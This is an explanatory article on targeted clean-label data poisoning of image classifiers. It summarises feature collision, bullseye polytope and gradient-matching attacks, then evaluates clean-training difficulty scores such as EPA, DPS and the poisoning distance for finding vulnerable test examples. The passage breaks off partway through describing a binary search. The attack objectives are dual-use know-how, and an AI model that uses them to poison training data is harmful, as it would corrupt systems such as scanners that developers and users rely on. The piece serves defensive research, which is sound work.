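# Predicting which examples are hard to poison from clean training alone

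## Targeted poisoning and why some examples resist it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model that tampers with its training data. Developers often gather that data from the web or from outside contributors, and few can vet every item, so an attacker may be able to insert tampered examples before training begins. Some poisoning attacks try to lower a model's overall accuracy, which a developer can notice by testing the model on trusted data. Targeted poisoning is harder to spot because the attacker picks a single input that the model will receive after training and tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer to it, while leaving its other answers mostly unchanged.

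In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tried to make image classifiers label a photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever without altering the photograph. They took pictures of Labradors from the training part of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and shifted the pixel values by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The altered pictures still looked like ordinary Labradors to a person and kept their correct label. These pictures made up 0.1% of the training set. A network trained on this set from random starting weights then classified the otter as a Labrador.

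*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) notes in another context that a tenth of a percent is the most that any one class can supply in a balanced data set of 1,000 classes. The attack therefore altered nearly all the Labrador images that the network learned from, yet the network's general performance would not have revealed it. Geiping and colleagues sketch a case with higher stakes, in which an attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag as safe. The scanner does well on its validation data and works properly in service until that bag comes through.

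In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to fool a finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and must later add the same pattern to the input. Targeted poisoning leaves the input unchanged, so it suits an attacker who cannot alter it, for instance because it is somebody else's email or a face in front of a staffed security desk.

### The threat model

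*Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines why targeted poisoning works on some inputs and fails on others. The 2026 revision, retitled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, differs in some of its findings. The threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, is as follows.

The target example, written $x_t$, is the one test example whose prediction the attacker wants to change. It has a true class $y_t$. The poison class $y_p$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker controls a set of training examples $D_p$, and the poison budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of the whole training set that these make up:

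$$\varepsilon = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_{tr}|}.$$

A typical budget is 1%. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a 1% budget is 500 images, or a tenth of one class.

The attacker may use only clean-label poisons, which are training examples that keep their correct labels and are altered too slightly for a person to see. This rule prevents the attacker from adding the target example to the training set under the wrong label and letting the network memorize it. It also means that a human reviewer who checks every label will find nothing to correct.

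The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker adds poisons to the clean data or replaces some of it with them. Xu and colleagues describe the attack as injecting poisons $D_p$ into a clean set $D_c$, but in their experiments, as in most work on targeted poisoning, the poisons replace clean images and the training set stays the same size. They acknowledge in the 2026 revision that replacing is notably easier for the attacker than adding, because it also reduces the amount of clean data.

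Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the clean training set, the network's architecture and the training procedure. Real attackers will often know less and have to practise on substitute models, which sharply reduces their success. Xu and colleagues choose the stronger attacker because a defender wants to measure the worst threat. Geiping and colleagues assume a somewhat less informed attacker, who knows the architecture but not the random starting weights of the victim's network or the random order and cropping of the images during training.

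An attack succeeds only if the retrained model assigns the target example to the poison class. If the attacker wants an otter classified as a Labrador and the model classifies it as a beaver, the attack has failed. Geiping and colleagues observe that the model usually stops assigning the target to its true class before it starts assigning it to the poison class, so counting any misclassification as a success would give higher success rates. All the attack papers discussed here use the strict definition for this kind of attack, so their definitions of success are comparable even where their set-ups are not.

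### An optimization problem inside another

Put formally, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p),\, w_*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell\big(D_c \cup D_p,\, w\big).$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for the loss, which is small when the model fits the data well. In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains the model as usual, looking for the weights $w_*$ that best fit the clean and poisoned examples together, without knowing about the target. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker chooses the poisons so that those same weights also fit the target example with the wrong label.

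The attacker's objective depends on the poisons only through the end result of training. To calculate exactly how a small change to one pixel of one poison would change the final prediction, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, which is infeasible for deep networks. Huang and colleagues approximated this calculation by looking only two training steps ahead, and averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisons would not fit one network too closely. The three attacks that Xu and colleagues use as benchmarks instead replace the attacker's objective with something easier to compute.

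### Three attacks and two ways of training

The earliest of them is feature collision, from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). A network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $b$ of the poison class and searches for an image $x$ that minimizes $\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\|x-b\|^2$, where $f$ computes the features, $x_t$ is the target example, and $\beta$ sets how closely $x$ must resemble $b$. The resulting image looks like $b$ to a person, but its features are close to the target's. When the victim trains on $x$ under its correct label, the boundary between the classes has to move to put $x$ on the poison class's side, and the target tends to end up on that side too.

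*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that surrounds the target example with several poisons in feature space. This works because a linear classifier that puts a set of points in one class also puts every point between them in that class. An earlier attack, convex polytope, used the same fact but stopped improving as soon as the target was just inside the cluster of poisons, so the target could easily fall outside it in a slightly different network. Bullseye polytope keeps the target near the middle by requiring the average of the poisons' features to match the target's features. It is also much faster to compute, because the attacker no longer has to search for how much weight to give each poison.

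Gradient matching, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, leaves feature space aside and works on the training process. During training a network repeatedly moves its weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss, and the gradient of the loss gives that direction. If the mislabelled target example were in the training set, its gradient would pull the weights towards the attacker's goal. The clean-label rule forbids that, so the attacker perturbs the poisons until their combined gradient points the same way, by minimizing

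$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w \ell\big((x_t,y_p),w\big),\ \sum_i \nabla_w \ell\big((x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i),w\big)\Big),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the faint change to the $i$-th poison. Geiping and colleagues compute this at the weights of one clean network and count on the effect carrying over to others. When they tracked the angle through actual training runs, the poisoned data kept pulling towards the poison class to the end. Clean data settled into pulling the other way. Ordinary training, in other words, works against the attacker, and the poisons have to outweigh it.

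How well each attack does depends heavily on how the victim trains. In training from scratch, all the weights start at random and every layer learns from the poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim takes over a network that somebody else has already trained. The version that matters most here keeps this network frozen as a feature extractor and trains only a new final layer on top of it. (Victims may also go on training the borrowed layers, which falls somewhere between the two.)

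A frozen extractor makes poisoning easier because the attacker can compute the features in advance and know they won't change during training. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 attacks, each with a different target example, on a frozen network that had to tell dogs from fish. One poison image was enough every time. They caution that this result is not general, because the final layer had more trainable weights than there were training images and so was bound to fit the poison. When they trained all the layers, a single poison stopped working, because the early layers adapted and moved the poison's features away from the target's and back among those of its own class. They then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to get target birds classified as dogs about 60% of the time.

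The attacks' success rates can differ very widely when the model is trained from random starting weights. Geiping and colleagues ran all three objectives within their own procedure against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at a 1% budget. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, bullseye polytope 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. But Aghakhani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, where bullseye polytope came first with 44% and gradient matching second with 32%. Xu and colleagues accordingly use gradient matching against models trained from scratch, feature collision against transfer learning, and bullseye polytope against both.

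### Nine hundred attacks on planes

All the percentages so far are averages over target examples, which is what papers on poisoning normally report. Geiping and colleagues say that some target images are easier to poison than others, and that testing every combination is infeasible. To avoid biasing the average, they draw ten random cases for each experiment, retrain eight CIFAR-10 networks on each poisoned data set and give the mean.

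Xu and colleagues examined the individual attacks behind such an average. They used gradient matching at a 1% budget to push each of the first 100 test images of the class "plane" in CIFAR-10 towards each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They ran each attack in eight independent trials with different starting weights and recorded its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the retrained model classified the target example as the poison class.

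In the 2026 revision the mean ASR is 78.94%, but individual attacks differ widely from that figure. Of the 900 attacks, 528 (58.67%) succeeded in all eight trials, while 157 (17.44%) succeeded in at most three. The 372 attacks that failed at least once have a mean ASR of about 49%. An attacker who picks a plane and a poison class at random will probably get an attack that succeeds every time, but has about a one in six chance of getting one that usually fails.

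The 900 attacks use only 100 images, all from one class, and a single attack method. The histogram also mixes differences between images with the considerable differences between poison classes for the same image.

### How much of the spread is luck

An ASR from eight trials is coarse, because it can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. If an attack has a true success rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the standard error of the measured rate over $n$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 8$ this is about 18 percentage points, and halving it would take 32 trials. The perfect scores may also overstate the true success rates, because an attack with a true rate of 90% has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight trials.

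Chance can decide whether poisoning succeeds even when the target example stays fixed. In the supplement to *MetaPoison*, Huang and colleagues took one picture of a bird, with dog as the poison class, and trained 72 networks at each of three poison levels. The networks within a level differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers tracked a loss that is negative when the network classifies the bird as a dog and positive when it does not. Without poison, the loss rose to around 12 and no network classified the bird as a dog. With a 5% poison budget, it fell to about −6 and nearly every network did. At 0.5%, it hovered around zero until training ended, and the seed decided whether the network classified the bird as a dog.

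They then identified the source of the randomness. Using the same bird and 500 poisoned dogs, they crafted the poisons six times from different seeds and trained 300 networks on each set. The six distributions of the loss were almost identical, so crafting the poisons again made practically no difference. But each distribution was wide and centred near zero, with about half the networks poisoned and half not, so the randomness came from the victim's training run. If a target's true poisoning rate is near 50%, as it is for this bird, a set of eight trials will show a rate of 25% or less, or 75% or more, 29% of the time. Two researchers could therefore test the same image and reach opposite conclusions about how hard it is to poison.

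Luck of this kind could not account for Xu and colleagues' whole histogram. If all 900 attacks had the same true success rate of 78.94%, eight trials each would produce perfect scores for about 15% of them and scores below 40% for about 1%. The observed shares are 58.67% and 17.44%. Seeds add noise to the ASR of any single attack, but the attacks must also differ a great deal in difficulty.

Huang and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. They attacked 20 airplane images with poisoned frog images, retrained at least a dozen networks for each target, and found that success rates varied widely between targets. They concluded that success depended more on the particular target image than on the pairing of true class and poison class. Twenty images is a small sample, and they trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 when comparing class pairs, but their conclusion fits what Xu and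 colleagues later found with more attacks.

A defender could find out which examples are vulnerable by attacking every one, but that would require crafting poisons and retraining several networks for each combination of target example and poison class. It would be far more convenient to predict which targets are easy or hard to poison from clean training alone. Shafahi and colleagues found an early hint that this might be possible. They took the 50 airplanes that a clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frogs. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of 30 airplanes chosen at random. With so few targets, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

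## Computing difficulty scores from clean training runs

Almost every network classifies certain test images correctly from early in training onward. Other images are classified correctly only late in training, by only some networks, or for only a few epochs before being misclassified again (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the harder an image is to classify, the easier it is to poison.

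In the first version, Xu and colleagues develop this idea from a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. A small shift in the boundary can change the predicted class of a point near it, but not of a point far away. They argue that distance from the boundary is an inadequate measure for neural networks because it ignores what happens during training. They therefore look at predictions over many epochs and many random restarts, each of which gives the network somewhat different weights. If an example's predicted class stays the same through thousands of these changes, a small number of poisons probably won't change it, but they may be enough if the class already flips between epochs in clean training.

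This intuition is incomplete because restarts and epochs change the weights in ways unrelated to the target example, whereas an attacker looks for a particular change that makes the model assign it the poison class. An example could stay correctly classified through thousands of random changes and still be misclassified after a chosen one. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires real attacks, as well as a numerical measure of how easy each example is to classify.

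### Ergodic prediction accuracy

The main score is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of all epochs and clean training runs in which the network classifies the example correctly. For a target example $x_t$ with true class $y_t$,

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{\big|\{(m,n) : f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}\big|}{MN},$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is the network from run $m$ after epoch $n$, and there are $M$ runs of $N$ epochs each. The top of the fraction counts the combinations of run and epoch at which the network gives $x_t$ its true class.

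To compute the score, a defender trains a network on the clean data from random starting weights and records the class it predicts for $x_t$ at the end of each epoch. The defender does this for $M$ runs of $N$ epochs, each from new random weights, and averages the $MN$ predictions. The target example $x_t$ must stay out of the training data, because a network trained on it could memorize its label. The defender can use the same runs to score any number of test examples.

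On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 100 times for 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions for each test image. They illustrate the range with three pictures of cars, whose EPAs are 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275. The networks classified the first car correctly in 3,995 of the 4,000 predictions, the second in 2,710 and the third in 110.

The word "ergodic" comes from the theory of random processes. It describes a process whose average over a long time equals its average over all the states that it visits in the long run. If training is ergodic, Xu and colleagues point out, EPA converges with large $M$ and $N$ to the probability that a network drawn from the long-run distribution of weights classifies the example correctly. But forty epochs from a random start is not a long run, and the early epochs count as much as the late ones. With $N$ fixed at 40, adding runs brings EPA closer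 to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that a network is right about the example after epoch $n$. This average mixes how early networks learn the example with how firmly they hold on to it. Suppose every network misclassifies an image for the first eight epochs and classifies it correctly for the other 32. Its EPA is 0.8. An image that a random fifth of the networks get wrong at every epoch, right up to the end, also has an EPA of 0.8. The intuition about fluctuating predictions suggests that this image should be easier to poison than the one that is merely learned late, but EPA cannot tell them apart.

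EPA also has a version that uses the network's confidence. A classifier normally ends with a softmax function, which turns its raw scores for the classes (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $p_{m,n}(y_t\mid x_t)$ is the number for the true class, the soft version is

$$\mathrm{EPA}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{m,n}(y_t\mid x_t).$$

Ordinary EPA increases by 1 for a car whether a network gives "car" 0.55 or 0.95, while the soft version keeps the difference. Xu and colleagues used predicted classes for training from scratch and confidence for transfer learning. They do not say why, but it is probably because transfer-learning runs share a frozen feature extractor and differ little, so predicted classes alone would leave many examples tied. The paper's first version equates confidence with logits, while the 2026 revision refers to softmax outputs.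 Anyone reproducing the score needs to know which was used, because logits can be negative or well above 1 and their average is not on the same scale as EPA.

### Scoring without the true label

EPA requires the true class of the target example. Researchers working on a benchmark have it, but the operator of a luggage scanner does not know in advance what is in the next bag. The first version names this as a limitation, and the 2026 revision responds with the dominant prediction score (DPS), the share of all epochs and runs that agree on the example's most frequent predicted class:

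$$\mathrm{DPS} = \max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \frac{\big|\{(m,n) : f_{m,n}(x_t)=y\}\big|}{MN}.$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all classes. The procedure is the same, except that the defender counts the predictions for every class and takes the largest share.

Suppose the target example is a picture of a car, and a defender trains two networks for five epochs each.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
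|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | truck | car | car | car | car |
| Run 2 | truck | truck | car | truck | car |

Six of the ten predictions are "car", so EPA is 0.6. "Car" is also the most frequent class, so DPS is 0.6 as well. The two scores are always equal when the dominant class is the true one.

The two scores disagree about another car, which the networks classify as a truck nine times out of ten and as a car once. Its EPA of 0.1 marks it as easy to poison, while its DPS of 0.9 marks it as hard. When the dominant class is wrong, the true class can have at most the remaining share of the predictions, so EPA is at most $1-\mathrm{DPS}$. The gap between the scores therefore grows as the networks predict the same wrong class more often.

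Which score is the better guide for this car may depend on the attacker's target class. If the target is "truck", the attack succeeds trivially because the clean network already predicts that class. If the target is "frog", the attack has to overcome a consistent prediction of "truck", and the high DPS may be the better guide. EPA measures how often networks are right, while DPS measures how stable their predictions are, and the argument from fluctuating predictions is about stability.

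Such cases are rare at the top of the DPS ranking and common at the bottom. Xu and colleagues ranked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by DPS and counted how often the dominant class was the true one. They report running totals, so subtracting consecutive totals gives the count for each fifth.

| Position in the DPS ranking | Running total correct | Correct within this fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 1,991 of 2,000 (99.55%) | 1,991 (99.6%) |
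| Second fifth | 3,927 of 4,000 (98.18%) | 1,936 (96.8%) |
| Third fifth | 5,705 of 6,000 (95.08%) | 1,778 (88.9%) |
| Fourth fifth | 7,113 of 8,000 (88.91%) | 1,408 (70.4%) |
| Lowest fifth | 8,024 of 10,000 (80.24%) | 911 (45.6%) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS closely tracks EPA among high-scoring examples, where they think it matters most. This suits a researcher who wants the hardest targets, but a defender looks for the easiest ones, at the low-scoring end of the table. The dominant class there is wrong more often than right, so the defender can't use it as a substitute for the missing label.

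The low end of the ranking is still useful for finding unstable examples. EPA can never exceed DPS, so a defender who investigates the lowest fifth will not waste time on images that are secure by EPA. But without the labels, this defender would miss 887 of the 1,976 images with a wrong dominant class, including 73 that rank in the top 4,000. All 887 have an EPA of at most 0.5, and the labels would show that networks usually misclassify them.

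The overall figure of 80.24% is puzzlingly low. In the first version, Xu and colleagues report clean test accuracies of 82.66% for cats, 85.73% for dogs and over 90% for each of the other eight classes, which implies at least 88.8% for the whole test set. The dominant class over training is correct for at least 860 fewer images than this accuracy implies. Early epochs could explain part of the gap, because an image that most networks learn only in the second half of training can have a wrong dominant class even though the finished networks classify it correctly. Neither version discusses the discrepancy, so the exact counts in the table deserve some caution.

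### What fewer runs cost

For TinyImageNet, whose networks take longer to train, Xu and colleagues used 8 runs instead of 100. Each run lasted 40 epochs, giving 320 predictions per image. A network changes only slightly between, say, epochs 20 and 21, so predictions from one run largely repeat each other. The number of runs therefore limits precision much more than the number of predictions does.

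EPA is the mean of $a_1,\dots,a_M$, where $a_m$ is the share of epochs in which run $m$ classifies the example correctly. Its standard error is $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those shares. In the example with two runs, the shares are 0.8 and 0.4, so $s$ is about 0.28. The standard error is then 0.2, which makes the EPA of 0.6 a very rough estimate.

The largest possible $s$ is about 0.5, which occurs when half the runs classify the example correctly at every epoch and the other half never do. The standard error is then 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.18 with 8. At an $s$ of 0.2, it is 0.02 with 100 runs and 0.07 with 8. Eight runs are therefore easily enough to separate an EPA of 0.99 from one of 0.03, but not to reliably separate 0.70 from 0.75, because at an $s$ of 0.2 the standard error of the difference is about 0.1, twice the gap.

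Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how much such noise changes a ranking. They trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and computed a range of difficulty scores for the training images, including mean accuracy over training, which is EPA applied to training images. They ranked the images by each score averaged over five runs, then compared that ranking with one from another five runs. Depending on the score, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3 to 10%), and the upper end of the 95% range was 10 to 40%. When they split the images by score into an easier and a harder half, 5 to 20% of the images changed halves.

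They also found that hard images have noisier scores than easy ones. But the scores of hard images are more spread out, while those of easy images are close together, so images at every level of difficulty change places in the ranking. These figures are for training images and cannot be applied exactly to test images, but they suggest that a ranking from only eight runs is good for sorting images into broad groups and poor for determining their exact positions. The most extreme examples in a noisy ranking also include some whose scores are extreme only by chance in those runs.

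### Signals from other research

EPA resembles earlier scores that researchers developed to find mislabelled images, discard redundant training data or study how networks learn. Most of these scores are for training examples. A defender who wants to use one on a test example has to handle an example that the network was not trained on and whose label may be unknown.

One well-known signal is the forgetting event. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define it as a change from correct to incorrect classification between one weight update and the next. Because checking every example after every update would take too long, they check an example only when it appears in a minibatch, the small group of training examples used for each update. This gives a lower bound on the true count. Five networks trained on CIFAR-10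 with different random seeds all learned 15,628 of the training images (31.3%) and never forgot them. The images forgotten most often tend to have unusual features. When the researchers deliberately scrambled a fifth of the labels, the images forgotten most often tended to be mislabeled ones.

Test examples never appear in a training minibatch, so a defender has to check them at fixed points, such as the end of each epoch. In the table of two runs above, run 1 contains no forgetting events and run 2 contains one, at epoch 4. An example that no network ever learns also has no forgetting events, which would make it look perfectly stable. Toneva and colleagues avoid this by sorting such examples as if networks had forgotten them infinitely often. A defender would need the same rule, because networks misclassify a much larger share of test examples than of training examples. A defender who doesn't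 have the true label could instead count every change in the predicted class, which gives one change for run 1 and three for run 2.

The area under the margin records how far the network is from changing its answer. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define it for a training example $x$ with assigned label $y$ as

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{i\neq y}z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big),$$

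where $z_i^{(t)}$ is the logit for class $i$ at epoch $t$ and $T$ is the number of epochs. If somebody has labelled a bird as a dog, the other pictures of birds pull the network towards "bird" while the wrong label pulls it towards "dog". For most of training the "bird" logit is higher, so the area under the margin is negative. Pleiss and colleagues stop measuring when the training procedure first lowers the learning rate (the size of each update), because after that the network starts to memorize wrong labels.

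A network cannot memorize the label of an example outside its training data, so a defender scoring a test example does not need to stop early to avoid memorization. Choosing $y$ is harder. If the defender knows the true class and uses it as $y$, the score works as before and contains more information than EPA, which keeps only the sign of each margin. Otherwise, the defender has to use the margin of the class the network predicts, which is never negative. An example that networks confidently misclassify then scores as high as one they confidently classify correctly, so the score has the same weakness as DPS.

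Kwok and colleagues also describe two scores that measure how much training on an example would change the network's weights. The gradient norm (GraNd) is the length of the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights. The error norm (EL2N) approximates GraNd with less computation. It is the length of the difference between the network's softmax output and the correct answer, $\|p(x)-e_y\|_2$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. If a network gives a car a probability of 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck", the error norm is about 0.57. The norm is 0 for a perfect answer and about 1.41 when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class.

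Researchers use both scores to discard training data early in training, and Kwok and colleagues likewise compute them at epoch 20. A defender who knows a test example's true class can compute the same scores for it without updating the weights. If the defender uses the predicted class instead, the scores measure the network's uncertainty. The gradient norm may be less relevant to gradient matching than it looks, because the attack uses the target example's gradient for the poison class, while the norm uses its gradient for the true class. The norm also measures only the gradient's length, but the attack depends on its direction.

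The variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much the network's sensitivity to each pixel of an image varies over training, averaged over the pixels. One calculates this sensitivity, the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixel, at several stages of training. A high VoG means the network keeps changing which parts of the image it relies on. A defender can calculate the gradients for an unseen image at any saved stage of training, but without a label has to choose which class's score to differentiate. Xu and colleagues suggest VoG as a possible replacement for EPA and leave the test to future work.

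Another approach records an example's loss at every stage of training and gives the whole trajectory to a second classifier, which sorts the examples into types. This retains information that an average discards, such as whether a network learned an example late or repeatedly forgot it. But calculating the loss requires the true label, and the second classifier has to be trained on trajectories whose type is already known. Sorting test examples by how easy they are to poison would therefore require attacking many of them first, which gives up much of the advantage of using clean training alone.

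At each layer of a trained network, an example can be classified by comparing its features with those of its nearest neighbours. The example's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this classification matches the network's final prediction and continues to match it at every later layer. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) is unusual among these works in also measuring prediction depth on held-out images. One of its experiments uses 250 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, and relates an image's average depth when held out to how often the networks classified it correctly. Because prediction depth depends on the network's own prediction and not on the true class, a defender could compute it for unlabelled test examples with little or no change.

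The score that needs the least adaptation is from Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They wanted a classifier to refuse inputs that it would probably get wrong, so they designed the score for unseen examples without labels. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during a single training run. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the checkpoint at time $t$ disagrees with the final network about the example's class, and 0 if it agrees. With time running from 0 to 1, the score is

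$$s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t},\qquad v_t=1-t^{k},$$

with $k=0.05$ in their main experiments. The weight $v_t$ shrinks over time, so an example whose disagreements come late gets a low score and the classifier rejects it. If no checkpoint disagrees, the classifier accepts the example outright. In the table of two runs, run 1 disagrees with its final answer only at epoch 1 and scores about 0.077. Run 2 disagrees at epochs 1, 2 and 4 and scores about 0.044.

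On CIFAR-10, refusing to classify the tenth of test images with the lowest scores reduced the error rate from 6.07% on all images to 1.83% on the rest, so that tenth contained about three quarters of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues also found that 25 to 50 checkpoints were enough for very competitive results, which suggests that recording predictions at 40 epochs, as Xu and colleagues do, captures most of the useful information from one run. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a network's predictions can settle on a wrong label, in which case their score fails in the same way as DPS.

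Their results also give some support to applying scores for training examples to a test set. Predictions for correctly classified test images settled on their final class much as those for training images did, with disagreement falling quickly to almost zero. Disagreement lasted much longer for misclassified test images.

Predicting a clean network's errors is a different task from predicting which examples an attacker can change. Xu and colleagues tested EPA and DPS against real attacks. They also tested three simpler signals: the network's final confidence in the true class and, in the first version of their paper, its final confidence in the poison class and the share of epochs and runs in which it predicts that class. None of the three predicted poisoning difficulty well. The other scores come from work with different aims and are only candidates for predicting poisoning difficulty.

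| Score | Original purpose | True label needed for a test example? | Status for targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Predicting poisoning difficulty | Yes | Tested in both versions |
| DPS | Predicting poisoning difficulty | No | Tested in the 2026 revision |
| Forgetting events | Studying and pruning training data | Yes, unless one counts all class changes | Candidate |
| Area under the margin | Finding mislabelled training examples | Yes, unless one uses the predicted class | Candidate |
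| Error norm and gradient norm | Pruning training data early | Yes, unless one uses the predicted class | Candidate |
| Variance of gradients | Ranking examples by difficulty | No, if one uses the predicted class | Candidate that Xu and colleagues name |
| Loss trajectories | Finding outliers and other groups in a data set | Yes | Candidate |
| Prediction depth | Studying example difficulty | No | Candidate |
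| Disagreement with the final prediction | Refusing uncertain test inputs | No | Candidate |

### How far the scores agree

These scores rank training images in largely the same order, so the choice between them should matter little, and a test of EPA should tell us something about the rest. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the scores over 40 runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. In a principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation, a single direction accounted for about 85% of it, and every score contributed almost equally to that direction. Kwok and colleagues interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

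*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which studies how vision networks fail in scientific fields, rescales forgetting, area under the margin, error norm, variance of gradients, prediction depth and other measures to between 0 and 1 and averages them, on the grounds that a combination is more robust. Kwok and colleagues used the common direction itself as a score and found that it varied from run to run about as much as the individual scores did, which suggests that combining scores is unlikely to make the ranking more repeatable. A composite may still cover more kinds of difficulty, but a defender who wants stable ranks should spend the effort on more training runs.

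Agreement between scores from a single run can also be misleading. Pairs of closely related scores, such as mean loss and mean accuracy, or gradient norm and error norm, vary together from one run to the next. If a run happens to go badly for an image, the image will look difficult on both scores, so the second adds little independent evidence.

Toneva and colleagues found that the number of forgetting events per image had a correlation of 89.2% between one seed and another, and of 97.6% between the totals from two groups of five seeds. These high correlations are compatible with the large changes in rank that Kwok and colleagues found, because a correlation over the whole data set mostly reflects the wide gap between very easy and very hard images. Many images have almost the same score as thousands of others, so a small change in score means a large change in rank.

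Difficulty scores also depend on the type of network, and more runs will not remove these differences. Kwok and colleagues compared networks of different widths, depths and designs and found statistically significant changes in difficulty for many images. For most of the scores they tried, eight well-chosen images were enough to tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 networks perfectly. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* reports that prediction depth is highly consistent across seeds and architectures, but it also finds closer agreement between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are both convolutional, than between VGG-16 and a plain multilayer network. Defenders should therefore compute scores with the architecture they plan to use.

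Kwok and colleagues scored only training images, so the scores may not agree as well on unseen examples. They found one dimension of difficulty, whereas several earlier studies that also varied which examples were in the training set had found two. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the additional dimension may be how difficult an example is when the network has not trained on it. If they are right, scores that are nearly interchangeable on training images could rank poisoning targets differently, because those targets are always test examples.

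## Scoring each wrong class separately

EPA and DPS each give a target example a single score, but in CIFAR-10 an attacker could choose any of nine wrong classes for it. Each choice is a separate attack, and some may be much harder than others for the same image.

Huang and colleagues looked into this because they had inherited two test cases from earlier work, turning birds into dogs and airplanes into frogs, and wanted to know whether these were typical. They ran attacks for all 100 combinations of true class and poison class in CIFAR-10. For each combination they attacked the first five test images of the true class and trained two networks per image. Poisoning could succeed for every combination, and the two inherited cases turned out to be about average. Trucks were the hardest images to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. Truck was also the least effective poison class, while car,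 cat, deer, frog and horse tied for the most effective. (In ten of the combinations the poison class is the true class, so success there is trivial.)

To make so many attacks practical, they trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a 10% poison budget. If that subset was balanced, the attacker altered every image of the poison class. With ten networks per combination, each success rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The result for each true class also depends on the same five images, so trucks may have seemed hard to poison only because those five images were. The ranking of poison classes is more reliable, because each poison class was tested on 45 images from the other nine classes.

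Xu and colleagues provide larger numbers at a more realistic budget. They used gradient matching with a 1% budget on the full training set to attack 100 images from each true class, half with the highest EPAs in the class and half with the lowest. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each image. In the first version of the paper, the mean ASR for ships is 67% with the hardest poison class and 93% with the easiest. For birds it is 60% and 84%, and for cats 92% and 99%. The gap averages about 15 percentage points over the ten true classes. Picking the highest and lowest of nine averages exaggerates the gap somewhat, but a defender who knows only a ship's EPA still misses a substantial effect of the poison class.

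### The poisoning distance

The first of their two class-specific scores is the poisoning distance, written $\delta$. It starts from a clean network with weights $w_c$. The defender computes the gradient that this network would have if it were about to train on the target example with the poison class as its label, then looks for the smallest single step against that gradient that makes the network predict the poison class:

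$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta\,g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_t,y_p),w_c\big).$$

The clean-label rule prevents the attacker from taking this step directly, so gradient matching only approximates its direction. The poisoning distance therefore measures how far the weights would have to move in the attacker's preferred direction, but not how well images of the poison class can be altered to move them that way.

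Xu and colleagues find $\delta$ by binary search. The defender computes $g$ once and then tries different step sizes, always starting again from the clean weights:

1. Try a step of 1. If the network does not yet predict the poison class, double the step until it does.
2. Keep two numbers, the largest step known to fail (initially 0) and the smallest known to succeed.
3. Try the step halfway between them, and replace one of the two numbers according to the result.
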